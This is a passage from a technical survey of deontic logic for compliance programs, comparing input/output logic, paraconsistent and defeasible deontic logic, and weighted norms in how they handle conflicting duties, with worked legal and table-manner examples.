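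The other fault affects duties that are not part of any conflict. Suppose that, besides making his three birthday promises, Bob has promised someone else to bake a cake and not to invite both John and Peter, while the law requires him to pay taxes and vote. Neither adaptive logic can derive that Bob ought to pay taxes. This would be a serious failure in a compliance program, which would miss a legal duty because of an unrelated conflict over party invitations. Strasser and colleagues leave the repair to later work.

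### Weakening without new content

Goble proposes another restriction, on how a program may rewrite a duty. Basic deontic logic (BDL) lets the program join duties freely, split them at "and", and apply the Smith pattern. The program may replace a sentence only with an elementary equivalent, such as one that reorders its parts or removes a double negation. BDL has no rule for deriving O(A or B) from O(A), and it does not treat "erase" as interchangeable with "erase and (erase or paint)".

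Every basic sentence in a derived duty must then already occur in the duties it came from. If no norm mentions the lobby, no conflict can produce a duty about it. BDL also handles the Smith, Jones, Roberts and Thomas examples without extra premises. BDL and a close variant are the two systems that passed all of Goble's tests but have no account of what their formulas mean.

The guarantee also excludes useful conclusions. A ban on disclosing a record no longer implies a ban on disclosing it on a Tuesday, because Tuesday doesn't appear in the original norm. The wording of norms also matters more, because two logically equivalent versions of a statute may have different consequences. Goble says that the choice of permitted rewritings still needs a justification.

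### Paraconsistent logic

A paraconsistent logic keeps aggregation and inheritance in full but blocks the step between them, from "E and not-E" to B. Relevant logics, for example, do this by requiring a conclusion to have something to do with its premises. Graham Priest's logic of paradox instead lets a sentence be both true and false. An argument is valid in it if the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, where "true" includes sentences that are also false. If E is both true and false while B is only false, then "E and not-E" is true and B is not, so the first does not entail the second.

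The DPM logics, like P2.1r, explode if one legal database asserts a duty and another denies it. A fully paraconsistent logic limits the damage from such contradictions as well as from conflicting duties, even when the contradiction comes from a permission that a user added by mistake.

The paraconsistent logic gives up the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B. If it kept this inference, E and not-E together would imply any B, because E gives "E or B", and not-E then gives B. The loss affects reasoning about facts as well as duties. From the facts that Smith fights or serves and that he doesn't fight, the program can no longer conclude that he serves. Smith's duty to serve is also lost, since "fight" might be both true and false in every acceptable situation. Thomas's duty to serve depends on the same inference, so it is lost too, but Jones and Roberts keep their duties. Some systems keep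 classical logic for facts and use a paraconsistent logic only for what is obligatory, which saves the inference about facts but not the one about duties.

Goble considers two ways to recover Smith's duty. One reads "fight or serve" as "if he does not fight, he serves", with a conditional strong enough to support the inference. The drafter would have to know that the law meant this. The other adds the premise that "Smith does not fight" is true and not also false. To state this premise, the language needs a way to say that a sentence is simply not true. But then one norm can require the firm to erase the record while another requires that "the firm erases the record" be simply not true. No situation satisfies both, even in this logic, so everything becomes obligatory again. Unless something rules out such conflicts, the designer has to choose between the Smith inference and safety from explosion.

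Vaz and Maruchi argue in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas* that paraconsistent logic gives a formally adequate but philosophically unsatisfying answer to Chisholm's puzzle, which doesn't rest on an inconsistency between duties. They would reserve this logic for genuine dilemmas. A program that uses it to tolerate the contradiction in Chisholm's puzzle still has a bad translation of the norms.

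### Conflict tolerance for web data

Robaldo and Pozzato arrived at similar restrictions in 2024 for a practical reason. Their system works on data in RDF, a standard web format for storing information as three-part statements such as (John, pays, the fee). Its rules are queries in the language SPARQL that add new statements, and a small program runs them repeatedly until they add nothing new.

A theorem prover can apply the rule from A to "A or B" only when a proof needs it. This program adds every statement its rules produce, so this rule would make it add alternatives endlessly, even if the data were consistent. A rule that derived everything from a contradiction would also make it add statements endlessly if the data contained one. Robaldo and Pozzato leave out both rules, though they would accept a restricted form of the first. For facts, they keep the inference from "A or B" and "not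 A" to B, which paraconsistent logics have to reject.

The system also needs its own way to express negation, because RDF treats a missing statement as unknown, not false. Robaldo and Pozzato therefore add a record that labels a statement as false. If the data also contain that statement as true, a rule links the two records as contradictory. The contradiction is then part of the data, where a person can look it up.

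The system should also report conflicts between norms, which they treat separately from contradictions. Two norms conflict when complying with one means violating the other, and this includes a permission that clashes with a prohibition.

The programmer has to specify in the rules, for example, that a single payment in cash is not a payment by card. Rules that create new items can run forever unless the programmer adds a check that the item doesn't exist yet. The system has no priorities among norms, because it covers only conflicts in which neither norm overrides the other. Robaldo and Pozzato did not design it for speed, although it is intended for large collections of web data.

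### The remedies compared

The table covers the remedies that restrict aggregation as well as those in this section.

| Remedy | Rule cut or restricted | What is lost | Who must supply extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic P | aggregation, entirely | Smith's duty to serve; any conclusion that needs two norms | nobody |
| P with a second operator, O-all | aggregation, except for duties that every source supports | combinations of duties without the stronger operator | the drafter, who marks those duties |
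| Joining only compatible or permitted pairs | aggregation | safety: a conflict still makes everything possible, or everything permitted, obligatory | for permitted pairs, the user, who adds permissions |
| Joining consistent selections of norms | reuse of conclusions as premises | guidance when nobody knows which norms were issued | the drafter, who lists the norms and decides where to split them |
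| Two-phase logic | joining after weakening | combinations of a derived duty with a new norm | the drafter, who enters norms as first-phase duties |
| P2.1r | aggregation, where a conflict is suspected | certainty that a conclusion will stand; the duty to save one of the twins, without an extension | nobody |
| DPM logics | inheritance, unless the duty is known to be permitted | Roberts's two duties; Thomas's duty to serve | the user, who finds the conflicts and adds safe permissions |
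| Adaptive DPM logics | inheritance, where a conflict is suspected | the same duties, and sometimes unrelated ones | nobody |
| BDL | adding "or"; most replacements of equivalents | applying a general ban to a case it doesn't mention; an account of what the formulas mean | the drafter, whose wording affects the results |
| Paraconsistent logic | the step from a contradiction to everything | the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, and so Smith's duty | the user, who states what cannot be both true and false |
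| Rules for web data | the same step; adding "or" | priorities among norms; most conclusions of the form "A or B" | the programmer, who states which actions exclude each other |

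## Computing duties from an explicit list of norms

All the remedies so far treat a norm as a sentence that begins with "ought" and limit what follows from it. A program can instead store the norms as data, outside the logic, and compute which duties they produce for a given set of facts. Joining consistent selections of norms is a partial step toward this, because it works only if the program knows which norms somebody issued. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, point out that standard deontic logic cannot record this information, since it represents the obligations that hold in a situation but not the norms that give rise to them.

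David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced the main logic of this kind, input/output logic, in 2000. Their paper *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2003) starts from the view that norms are neither true nor false, though people can obey them, violate them, or criticise them in the light of other norms. Most deontic logics nevertheless apply "and", "or" and "not" to norms as if they were statements of fact.

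In input/output logic, a norm is a pair of ordinary sentences, (condition, duty). The duty to erase unlawfully processed data becomes (unlawful, erase), which corresponds to O(erase | unlawful) with the order reversed. An unconditional norm has a trivially true condition, as in (always, file accounts). Since a pair is not a sentence, the program can't negate it or combine it with other sentences. Logic only prepares the facts that go into the list and unpacks the duties that come out, a role Makinson and van der Torre describe as that of a "secretarial assistant".

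### Four ways to compute the duties

The simplest operation, out1, has three steps:

1. Work out everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. Collect the duty of every norm whose condition is among those consequences.
3. Work out everything that follows logically from the collected duties.

In symbols, out1(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))). N is the list of norms, A is the set of facts, and Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X. N(X) is the set of duties from the norms whose conditions are in X.

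The facts don't pass into the output. If a firm must process data lawfully but has not done so, the output contains "lawful" and the facts contain "not lawful", so the program can compare the two and report a violation. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, contrasts this with writing the norm as an ordinary "if … then" sentence, which would contradict the facts. Parent and van der Torre note a different problem with logics in which every sentence is obligatory given itself. Given unlawful processing, such a logic makes unlawful processing obligatory, so the duty that the firm violated disappears.

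Three further operations add reasoning by cases, the reuse of duties as inputs, or both.

| Operation | What it adds | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| out1 | nothing | the three steps above |
| out2 | reasoning by cases | computes out1 for every complete description of the world that fits the facts, and keeps what all the results share |
| out3 | reuse | adds the collected duties to the facts and repeats step 2 until no further norm applies |
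| out4 | both | works like out2, but uses only descriptions in which every norm that applies is obeyed |

An example adapted from Steen shows the differences. A firm that collects data must register, and a firm that buys data must notify the regulator. A firm that registers or notifies must appoint a contact person. An auditor may know that the firm both collects and buys data, or only that it does at least one of the two.

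| Operation | The firm collects and buys data | The firm collects or buys data |
|---|---|---|
| out1 | register; notify | nothing |
| out2 | register; notify | register or notify |
| out3 | register; notify; appoint | nothing |
| out4 | register; notify; appoint | register or notify; appoint |

"Nothing" means nothing beyond logical truths. In the right-hand column, no norm is triggered under out3, because the facts don't settle which condition is true. Only out4 yields the duty to appoint someone, because it first derives that the firm must register or notify, which is enough to trigger the last norm.

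Of the rules discussed earlier, out1 allows strengthening the antecedent, aggregation and inheritance. Out2 adds the joining of conditions, and out3 adds the careful form of chaining.

### Why these operations still explode

All four operations include strengthening, aggregation and inheritance, the rules that together produced an explosion from the three table manners. Suppose that the list contains (always, not erase) from a tax statute and (unlawful, erase) from the data regulation, and that the firm has processed data unlawfully. Step 2 collects "erase" and "not erase". Step 3 then derives everything from this contradiction, including a duty to paint the lobby. Keeping the norms outside the logic prevents the conflict from affecting the program's beliefs about the facts, but the program still derives every possible duty.

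The two operations with reuse have another fault, which a single violated duty is enough to cause. Suppose the list contains (always, lawful) and (bank, hold reserves), and the facts do not imply that the firm is a bank. After unlawful processing, out3 adds "lawful" to facts that already include "not lawful". This contradiction entails that the firm is a bank, so the duty to hold reserves follows. Every norm on the list applies, whatever its condition. The output may still be consistent, in which case a check for contradictory duties would not reveal the mistake.

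### Selecting norms that fit together

Makinson and van der Torre's remedy, constrained input/output logic, leaves out just enough norms to make the output consistent:

1. Choose one of the four operations.
2. Decide whether the output must be consistent only with itself, or also with the facts.
3. Find every largest subset of the norms whose output passes this check. A subset is largest if no bigger subset that contains it also passes.
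4. Compute the output of each of these subsets.
5. Accept the duties that appear in all the outputs, or those that appear in at least one.

Sun and Robaldo, in *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic*, call the two options in step 5 skeptical and credulous.

Suppose we add (always, file accounts) to the earlier conflicting norms about erasing. There are now two largest subsets, and both contain the duty to file. One also contains the tax statute, and the other contains the data regulation. The skeptical result is that the firm must file its accounts. The credulous result also includes a duty to erase and a duty not to erase. Neither subset contains a norm about the lobby, so no duty to paint it follows. The program must keep the two subsets' outputs separate, because merging them and then applying logic would bring the explosion back.

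When all the norms are unconditional, this is the same as joining consistent selections of norms, and Smith's duty to perform alternative service follows as before. Bob's three birthday promises have three largest consistent subsets, each omitting one promise. Under skeptical reasoning, Bob must invite John or Peter. The omitted promises also provide the conflict report needed in Bob's case.

To illustrate a violation, Makinson and van der Torre adapt an example from Prakken and Sergot. One norm bans fences and dogs at a cottage. Another requires the owner to put up a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog. In the example, the cottage has a dog. With out1, the two checks in step 2 give different results.

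| The output must be consistent with | Largest subsets | Skeptical result |
|---|---|---|
| itself | the ban alone; the dog rule alone | neither a fence nor a dog, or else a fence and a sign |
| itself and the facts | the dog rule alone | a fence and a sign |

The stricter check removes the ban because the ban requires there to be no dog, and there is one. This gives the owner usable instructions. In Chisholm's puzzle, the same check applied to out3 removes the man's duty to go, leaving only his duty not to tell the neighbours he is coming.

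However, the stricter check can remove too much when the facts can still change. Makinson and van der Torre consider a milder dog rule that requires only a sign. The full output is then "no fence, no dog, and a sign", which contradicts the facts but not itself. If the owner can still give the dog away, removing the ban leaves out a duty the owner can fulfil. The check should therefore include only settled facts.

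A builder who wants reuse has less choice about what to check. In the bank example, "lawful" and "hold reserves" are consistent with each other, so checking the output alone keeps both norms and the mistaken duty to hold reserves. Checking the output against the facts removes the norm that the firm violated, and that duty disappears. Steen notes that violated duties are then missing from the output. A compliance program would have to find them separately, for instance by comparing the duty of each norm that out1 triggers with the facts.

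The constrained version also explains the three outcomes in Makinson's circle of dinner invitations. In this example, inviting Alice creates a duty to invite Bob, inviting Bob creates a duty to invite Carol, and inviting Carol creates a duty not to invite Alice. Once Alice is invited, there are three largest subsets of these norms that are consistent with inviting her, each with two norms. Sun and Robaldo compute that the credulous result is to invite both Bob and Carol, and that the skeptical result requires no further invitations.

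### How the division of norms changes the result

The result of Makinson and van der Torre's method depends on how the drafter divides up the norms, a weakness they discuss. The cottage ban can be written as one norm, (always, no fence and no dog), or as two, (always, no fence) and (always, no dog). The table gives the results when there is a dog and the output must be consistent with that fact.

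| List of norms | Skeptical result |
|---|---|
| ban as one norm, with the dog rule | a fence and a sign |
| ban as two norms, with the dog rule | if there is a fence, there must be a sign |
| ban as one norm, without the dog rule | nothing |
| ban as two norms, without the dog rule | no fence |

Splitting the ban helps if there is no dog rule. The dog has made it impossible to comply with the whole ban, but this is no reason to allow a fence, and the separate ban on fences still applies. If there is a dog rule, splitting does harm because the separate ban conflicts with the duty to have a fence. The owner then no longer has a definite duty to put up either a fence or a sign.

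A program could split every duty at "and" automatically. Makinson and van der Torre doubt that this suits other examples of the same form, and say it "looks suspiciously like hacking". The earlier drafting test gives a better reason to split the ban, since the owner should avoid a fence even when it is too late to avoid a dog. The drafter must then state that the dog rule overrides the ban on fences, which requires ranking the norms.

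### Output without weakening

A designer can also build the consistency check into the rules. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, by Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, classifies sixteen input/output logics, eight of which have such a check. Four of these eight give up inheritance, which this literature calls weakening of the output. The other four keep it and explode despite the check because, as van Fraassen found, "erase" can be weakened to "erase or paint", which is compatible with "not erase".

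In the simplest of these four, A is obligatory if some non-empty set of triggered norms meets two conditions. A must be logically equivalent to the combination of all their duties, and A must be consistent with the conditions of those norms. For the firm with a conflict about erasing and a duty to file, this produces exactly five duties, apart from equivalent wordings:

- erase;
- do not erase;
- file;
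- erase and file;
- file and do not erase.

Nothing about the lobby can appear, because no norm mentions it.

The check against the conditions also prevents the pragmatic oddity. Suppose people ought to keep their promises, and ought to apologise if they don't. After someone breaks a promise, the logic derives a duty to keep it and a duty to apologise. It doesn't combine them into a duty to do both, because keeping the promise contradicts the condition for apologising, which is that the promise was broken. Because it still derives the violated duty, this logic is more convenient for reporting violations than the constrained version with the stricter check. It is also monotonic, so adding a norm never removes a duty.

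The logic can no longer split a combined duty into separate ones. Jones must tell a joke and sing a song, but has no separate duty to tell a joke. Similarly, Smith must serve and not fight, but has no separate duty to serve. The approach is therefore better suited to checking whole plans than to answering questions about single acts.

Reasoning by cases also needs a new rule. Suppose people ought not to drive when it snows, and ought to drive carefully when it rains. With weakening, a program can turn both duties into "do not drive, or drive carefully" and then join the conditions. Olszewski and colleagues do this in a single step, by inferring O(A or C|B or D) from O(A|B) and O(C|D). The program can then conclude that when it snows or rains, people ought either not to drive or to drive carefully, but it can't add arbitrary alternatives to a duty.

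### Keeping earlier duties attached

Reusing a duty to trigger another norm can produce bad advice even when no norms conflict. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. Ordinary deontic detachment lets us derive that you ought to eat heartily, which is poor advice if you don't exercise.

Parent and van der Torre (2014), in *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning*, conclude only that you ought to exercise and eat heartily. The derived duty stays attached to the duty it came from. This is the repair that kept "go and tell" together in Chisholm's puzzle, and the paper makes it into a complete logic with three rules:

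- strengthening the antecedent;
- replacement of equivalents;
- from O(A|B) and O(C|A and B), infer O(A and C|B).

Weakening has to go, because it would separate "eat heartily" from "exercise and eat heartily".

In an example of the logic, a man ought to attend a meeting on 5 August. If he is going to be absent, he ought to send a note on 2 August explaining his absence; otherwise, he ought not to send one. Without facts about what he will do, the program derives a duty to attend and send no note, but no separate duty to send no note. Given the fact that he will be absent, it derives a duty to send the note. It also keeps the duty to attend and send no note, which remains a sensible plan because on 2 August he can still change his mind.

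The rules also allow the program to combine the two plans into an impossible duty to attend, send a note and send no note. Without weakening, this duty doesn't make every action obligatory, but a planner would have to discard it. Some of the logics in Olszewski and colleagues' classification block the combination by adding a consistency check to the third rule.

Attached duties also recover some of the conclusions lost in Smith's case. Suppose anyone who performs alternative service must enrol in a course. The program derives no separate duty to serve, but "serve and do not fight" entails "serve", which triggers the course norm. The result is a duty to serve, not fight, and enrol.

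Parent and van der Torre prove that, in this logic, adding a derived conditional duty to the list of norms never changes the output, so the program can safely store its conclusions. The constrained version lacks this property, and so does joining consistent selections of norms. For example, after a conflict about erasing, a stored duty to erase or paint would bring back the duty to paint.

### Giving each norm its own constraints

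Constrained input/output logic applies the same consistency check to every norm. *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, published in December 2025, instead gives each norm its own constraints. A norm has a condition, a duty, and a list of things that would block it. For example, under one religious norm, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin unless it is night. Night blocks only this norm. A drafter could similarly write that a firm must erase unlawfully processed data unless a court has ordered it to preserve them.

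The drafter also specifies for each norm whether a condition refers to a fact or to a duty. "If the firm appoints an officer" requires an actual appointment, while "if the firm ought to appoint an officer" requires only the obligation. Under Out3, this choice is fixed for the whole list because every derived duty can trigger further norms.

Each line of a proof carries two control sets. One lists what the assumptions must entail for the line to hold, and the other lists what they must not entail. A proof can follow all the rules and still end in a line that doesn't meet these conditions. For example, if p holds by default, it is possible to derive p while assuming not-p, but the line's control set shows that the default doesn't apply. A program must therefore check the control sets before it uses a conclusion.

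The logic is credulous, so it accepts a duty if at least one consistent way of applying the norms supports it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* defends this by arguing that a skeptical approach would rule out too many duties. It also proves that adding another norm never removes a duty accepted in this way. A drafter who discovers an exception therefore can't just add it as a new norm. If the list gained a separate norm against wearing tefillin at night, the logic would accept both the duty to wear them and the duty not to. The drafter instead has to find every norm the exception affects and write the exception into that norm's constraints.

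### Keeping permissions in a separate list

An explicit list can also contain norms that grant permissions. The earlier drafting rules distinguished these permissions from the absence of a prohibition. In input/output logic, A is strongly permitted if it is in the output of all the duty norms together with at most one permissive norm. The limit is one because permissions don't always combine. Olszewski and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is allowed to drink and allowed to drive, but not to do both together.

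Storing permissions separately also solves the problem of Yilmaz, whose religion forbids alcohol but the law allows it. The prohibition and the permission are pairs in different lists, so entering both creates no contradiction. The program can report that drinking is both forbidden and strongly permitted.

A legislator may also want to know whether a proposed ban would clash with a permission already granted. Sun and Robaldo describe a code in which people with a salary must pay tax and people over 18 may vote. Having a salary doesn't imply being over 18, so the code doesn't directly permit people with a salary to vote. But banning people with a salary from voting would conflict with the existing permission for those over 18. Makinson and van der Torre therefore call voting dynamically permitted for people with a salary.

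### Tracing duties and computing them

An explicit list of norms is useful in practice mainly because a user can trace each duty to the norms that produced it. Steen's program, rio, prints a finite list of duties from which all the others follow. Without that list, someone in a new situation would have to guess which duties to ask about and might miss one.

Steen tested rio on a dispute between the European Court of Justice and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The European court had upheld the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme. In May 2020, the German court refused to follow that ruling because the European court had omitted a step the German court considered essential. Steen entered the situation as seven facts and nine norms, two of which are identical. Without constraints, output with reuse was contradictory.

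The constrained version found three largest subsets of norms. One represents the European court's position that the ruling was methodically sound. The other two treat the omission as an error, but differ over whether the German court must follow the ruling anyway. The skeptical output required the European court to assess proportionality and to interpret the law without applying it to the case. It also required the German court to follow the ruling if it was methodically sound. The program separated the duties common to all three positions from the contested ones and showed which norms each position leaves out, but it didn't decide the dispute.

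Explaining why something is not a duty takes more work. In a logic based on possible situations, the program can present a situation in which every obligation is met and the act isn't done. Olszewski and colleagues point out that input/output logic has no such counterexamples. For its original operations, the program can instead compute the whole output and show that the act isn't in it.

Steen's method can require many calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of sentences can all be true together. For a list of n norms, out1 needs n calls, and out3 needs at most a number proportional to n squared. Finding the largest consistent subsets can take around 2 to the power n calls, which is more than a billion for 30 norms. Steen notes that better search techniques would help in practice but would not change the worst case.

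Complexity results confirm that the constraints make duties harder to compute. Without constraints, deciding whether something is a duty is about as hard as deciding whether a sentence is a logical truth. Adding them means the program must search through candidates, and testing each candidate is a problem of that kind. Sun and Robaldo consider this complexity moderate, because reasoning in ordinary modal logic is in general at least as hard.

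These figures also assume propositional logic, the only kind rio supports. A norm about every customer has to be written out once for each customer, which makes the list longer. *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL* (Farjami and Pasetto, 2026) translates the constrained version into a more expressive logic so that general-purpose provers can work with it. With out1, a simpler way to save time is to discard the norms that the facts don't trigger before searching for consistent subsets, since those norms can't affect the output.

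## Ranking norms and letting exceptions defeat them

Constrained input/output logic separated the three positions in the dispute between the German and European courts, but did not determine which to adopt. A program that has to act needs a way to decide which norm takes priority. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, list three priority rules that are common in systems of interacting programs. These give priority to the more specific norm (*lex specialis*), the more recent norm (*lex posterior*), or the norm from the higher authority (*lex superior*).

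### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic lets a program draw a conclusion from a norm unless a competing norm defeats it. In the version that Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2022), in *Avoiding pragmatic oddity*, describe, the program works with facts, rules, and a superiority relation, which states which of two rules prevails when their conclusions clash. Rules have different strengths:

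- A strict rule always yields its conclusion when its conditions hold.
- A defeasible rule yields its conclusion unless an opposing rule gets in the way.
- A defeater only blocks the opposite conclusion. For example, a pending lawsuit could suspend a duty to erase a record without creating a duty to keep it.

Some rules classify facts, such as the rule that a person under 18 is a minor. Others create duties or permissions. A rule that creates a duty can also list fallback duties, each of which takes effect only when someone has violated the one before it.

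The two rules below illustrate how this works. Both are defeasible, and the tax rule is superior to the data rule.

| Rule | Condition | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data rule | none | process the record lawfully; failing that, erase it; failing that, pay compensation |
| Tax rule | the record matters for tax | do not erase the record |

To derive a duty, the program must find an applicable rule that supports it. For each rule that supports the opposite, the program must then either show that the rule doesn't apply or find a superior, applicable rule that supports the duty. Suppose the firm has processed a tax record unlawfully and has not erased it.

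1. O(process lawfully) follows from the data rule, since no rule supports the opposite.
2. The firm has violated this duty, so the data rule now supports O(erase).
3. The tax rule applies and opposes O(erase). No rule for erasing is superior to it, so O(erase) does not follow.
4. O(not erase) follows from the tax rule. The data rule opposes it, but the tax rule is superior.
5. The firm owes no compensation, because the data rule requires compensation only after a violated duty to erase, and the firm never had that duty.

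If the record doesn't matter for tax, the tax rule doesn't apply. The firm then has to erase the record, and owes compensation if it doesn't.

A conflict can't cause an explosion here, because the program derives a duty only if some rule names it. The program can't weaken "erase" to "erase or paint the lobby", because this version of the logic can't express such a duty. Governatori and colleagues also prove that the program never derives both a duty and its opposite if the facts are consistent and the superiority relation has no cycles.

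The restriction prevents a drafter from entering Smith's legal duty to fight or perform alternative service as it stands. The drafter could instead write "if Smith ought not to fight, he ought to perform alternative service", which gives the right answer but requires the drafter to do the reasoning instead of the machine.

In the worst case, the method is much faster than constrained output, because the time it needs to compute all the duties grows linearly with the size of the rule set.

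### Keeping a promise and apologising for breaking it

A logic that joins duties also has to avoid the pragmatic oddity, in which aggregation combines a duty to keep a promise and a duty to apologise for breaking it into a single duty to do both. Governatori and colleagues accept that both duties can hold at the same time and object only to the joint duty, because nobody can comply with it.

The solution is to join two duties only if neither depends on the violation of the other. An earlier version of the logic checked this using the order of the proof. The program could join the duties if it had derived the duty to apologise before it recorded that the promise was broken. The result therefore depended on the order in which the program worked. If the person also had to apologise for arriving late, the program might derive the duty to apologise from the lateness and join the duties, or derive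 it from the broken promise and keep them separate.

The 2022 version tests whether the duty to apologise depends on the broken promise. The program removes the fact that the promise was broken, along with every rule that could establish it, and runs the remaining rules. If the duty to apologise disappears, it depended on the violation, so the program does not join the two duties. If the lateness still supports the duty to apologise, the program joins them.

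This test also finds indirect dependence. For example, one rule might classify a broken promise as a breach, and another might require an apology for any breach. A program that compared only the condition "breach" with the duty to keep the promise would miss the dependence.

A violation can even support a duty by removing an exception to it. Suppose a firm must process data lawfully and must publish a report, but must not publish while a confidentiality agreement is in force. The agreement is normally in force, but unlawful processing suspends it. The firm must then publish, although the rule about publishing doesn't mention the violation. When the program removes the violation, the agreement takes effect again and the duty to publish disappears, so the program does not combine the duty to publish with the duty to process lawfully.

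The test can also let a program join duties in pairs but not all together. Suppose a firm must file accounts and report a data breach, and must pay a fine if it fails to do one or both. It has done neither. The program can join "file" with "pay", because the missing report would still justify the fine, and it can join "report" with "pay" because the missing accounts would too. But it can't join all three, since a firm that had both filed and reported would owe no fine.

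Checking one joint duty takes time polynomial in the size of the rule set, which is manageable, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each duty added. The program therefore checks only the joint duties that appear in the rules or that a user asks about.

### Telling an exception from a violation

In the tax example, somebody had to tell the program which rule was superior. A program can work out some priorities itself by comparing the norms' conditions. In Parent's two-tiered semantics, which ranks situations separately by how normal and how ideal they are, one norm overrides another if:

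- their duties cannot both be fulfilled;
- the overriding norm has a strictly more specific condition;
- the general duty could still be fulfilled when that condition holds.

The last requirement separates exceptions from violations. A guest can eat asparagus without using their fingers, so the asparagus norm overrides the general ban on eating with fingers. Forrester's norm "if you kill, kill gently" does not override the ban on killing, because nobody can obey that ban while killing. The ban therefore still applies, and the killer has violated it.

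Parent ranks normality and ideality by different methods because of the same distinction. Suppose people normally don't eat asparagus, but normally do at a restaurant. Eating it at a restaurant goes against only the general expectation, while not eating it there goes against the more specific one and is therefore less normal. Duties work differently because an exception suspends the general norm.

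A builder can get part of this effect by rewriting the norms so that each norm's condition excludes cases where a more specific norm overrides it. The ban on eating with fingers, for example, becomes a ban that applies only when there is no asparagus. Parent proves that constrained output then gives exactly the duties that hold in all the best situations, as on Hansson's account. The proof leaves out the normality ranking. For Parent's own definition of obligation, Parent proves only that every duty in the constrained output is an obligation, not that every obligation is in the constrained output.

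Specificity also depends on how the drafter writes the norms. Suppose the tax statute reads "keep the record" and the data regulation reads "if the processing was unlawful, erase the record". The data regulation has the more specific condition, so it overrides the tax statute. If the tax statute instead reads "if the record matters for tax, keep it", neither condition is more specific, and the conflict remains. The drafter may have meant the same law by both wordings, so a builder should check every priority that a program infers from conditions.

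Some apparent conflicts need no ranking. In *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent use three standard ranking-based logics to revisit Benzmüller and Parent's norms about erasing unlawfully processed data and keeping the rest. If the program treats unlawful processing as settled, it derives both a duty to erase and a duty to keep. This is a contradiction in the two stronger logics, and in the weakest one every unconditional duty follows.

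Ciabattoni and colleagues add a second kind of unconditional duty, labelled with the fact that gave rise to it. The duty to erase carries the label "unlawful", while the duty to keep describes what holds before we know anything about the case, so the two no longer clash. The label also helps explain to a user why the firm must erase the data. The labels don't settle real conflicts between norms, which Ciabattoni and colleagues leave unresolved.

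### Whether the later or the more specific norm should win

Olson and colleagues argue that preferring the more specific norm is unnecessary. They consider someone whose instructions change over time, such as a sister who says "Do not help me cook" and weeks later says "Help me cook these vegetables". Their logic uses everything she has said to infer what she now requires. By inheritance, a duty to help cook is also a duty to help, and a ban on cooking covers cooking vegetables. A later statement blocks any such inference it contradicts.

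One program for reasoning about norms provably lets the later norm win wherever two norms really conflict, but how much of the earlier norm it cancels depends on the order. Suppose someone tells the program "You cannot cook vegetables" and then "You must help cook vegetables". The second statement creates an exception to the first, so the program still infers a ban on cooking peppers. If the statements come in the reverse order, the ban cancels the earlier duty entirely.

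In other cases, the more specific norm seems to override the general one regardless of order. If she says "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables", in either order, cooking vegetables is forbidden. But these norms don't conflict, since one can cook something else. Olson and colleagues call the preference for specific norms a "red herring" because it gives the right answer only when the norms don't conflict.

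Their argument works for more specific acts, but not for more specific conditions. Suppose someone says "If you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers" and later "Do not eat with your fingers". Their proof about direct conflicts implies that the later ban also covers asparagus. Under Parent's semantics, the exception survives in either order. Cancelling the exception may be right for a person who has changed their mind, but not for a list of table manners in no particular order. Olson and colleagues note that Horty, who was more concerned with legal theory, treated norms as a set without an order. Dates also can't settle a conflict between two sections of the same statute.

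### Weighing violations against each other

Another way to resolve conflicts is to give each norm a weight and choose the action that does the least harm. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) combines this method with a deliberately simple logic. A duty or ban may concern a single act or another norm, but its content can't contain "and" or "or". A norm's conditions can still be complex and can refer to what an agent believes.

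With this restriction, reasoning about duties and facts needs only ordinary propositional logic. Checking whether a set of norms is consistent is then NP-complete, as it is for a set of ordinary propositional sentences. Ross's paradox disappears because "post or burn" can't be the content of a duty. A duty to erase a record and a ban on erasing it can both hold without contradiction, and nothing follows about the lobby. As in defeasible deontic logic, though, nobody can directly enter Smith's duty to fight or serve.

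The main example is a self-driving car with two norms. It must move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching, with a weight of 1, and must not move right if there is a cyclist on that side, with a weight of 2. The car detects the emergency vehicle but can't tell whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving violates the norm with weight 2 and staying violates the norm with weight 1, so the car stays. If there is no cyclist, moving would have violated neither norm.

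Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid this mismatch by rewriting the norms in terms of the car's beliefs. The car must not move right if it can't rule out a cyclist, and must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist. These norms never apply together, so their relative weights don't matter. Under some further conditions, a program can quickly translate decisions about such norms into weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with good solvers. If the car's beliefs are also accurate, the solution is the best decision in the car's actual situation. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented or tested the translation.

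Weights also give a reasonable answer about Marcus's twins. Suppose the duty to save each twin has a weight of 1 and the agent can save only one. The violated duties then have a total weight of 1 if the agent saves either twin and 2 if the agent saves neither. This agrees with Brink's view that the agent must save one or the other. Weights suit fallback duties too, because the total is always higher for someone who breaks a promise and doesn't apologise than for someone who breaks it and apologises.

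Exceptions are harder to handle. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving more specific norms higher weights. Suppose the general ban on eating with one's fingers has a weight of 1, and the duty to use them for asparagus has a weight of 2. A guest with asparagus should then use their fingers, which incurs a penalty of 1. But avoiding asparagus incurs no penalty, so a program that chooses the menu will never serve it. This is the fallacy of the prohibited exception again. The drafter can prevent it by limiting the general ban to meals without asparagus.

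Weights also add up, so three violations with a weight of 1 are worse than one with a weight of 2. A program may therefore break an important norm to comply with several minor ones. If no number of minor violations should justify breaking the important norm, its weight has to exceed the sum of all the others.

### A supervisor for a learning agent

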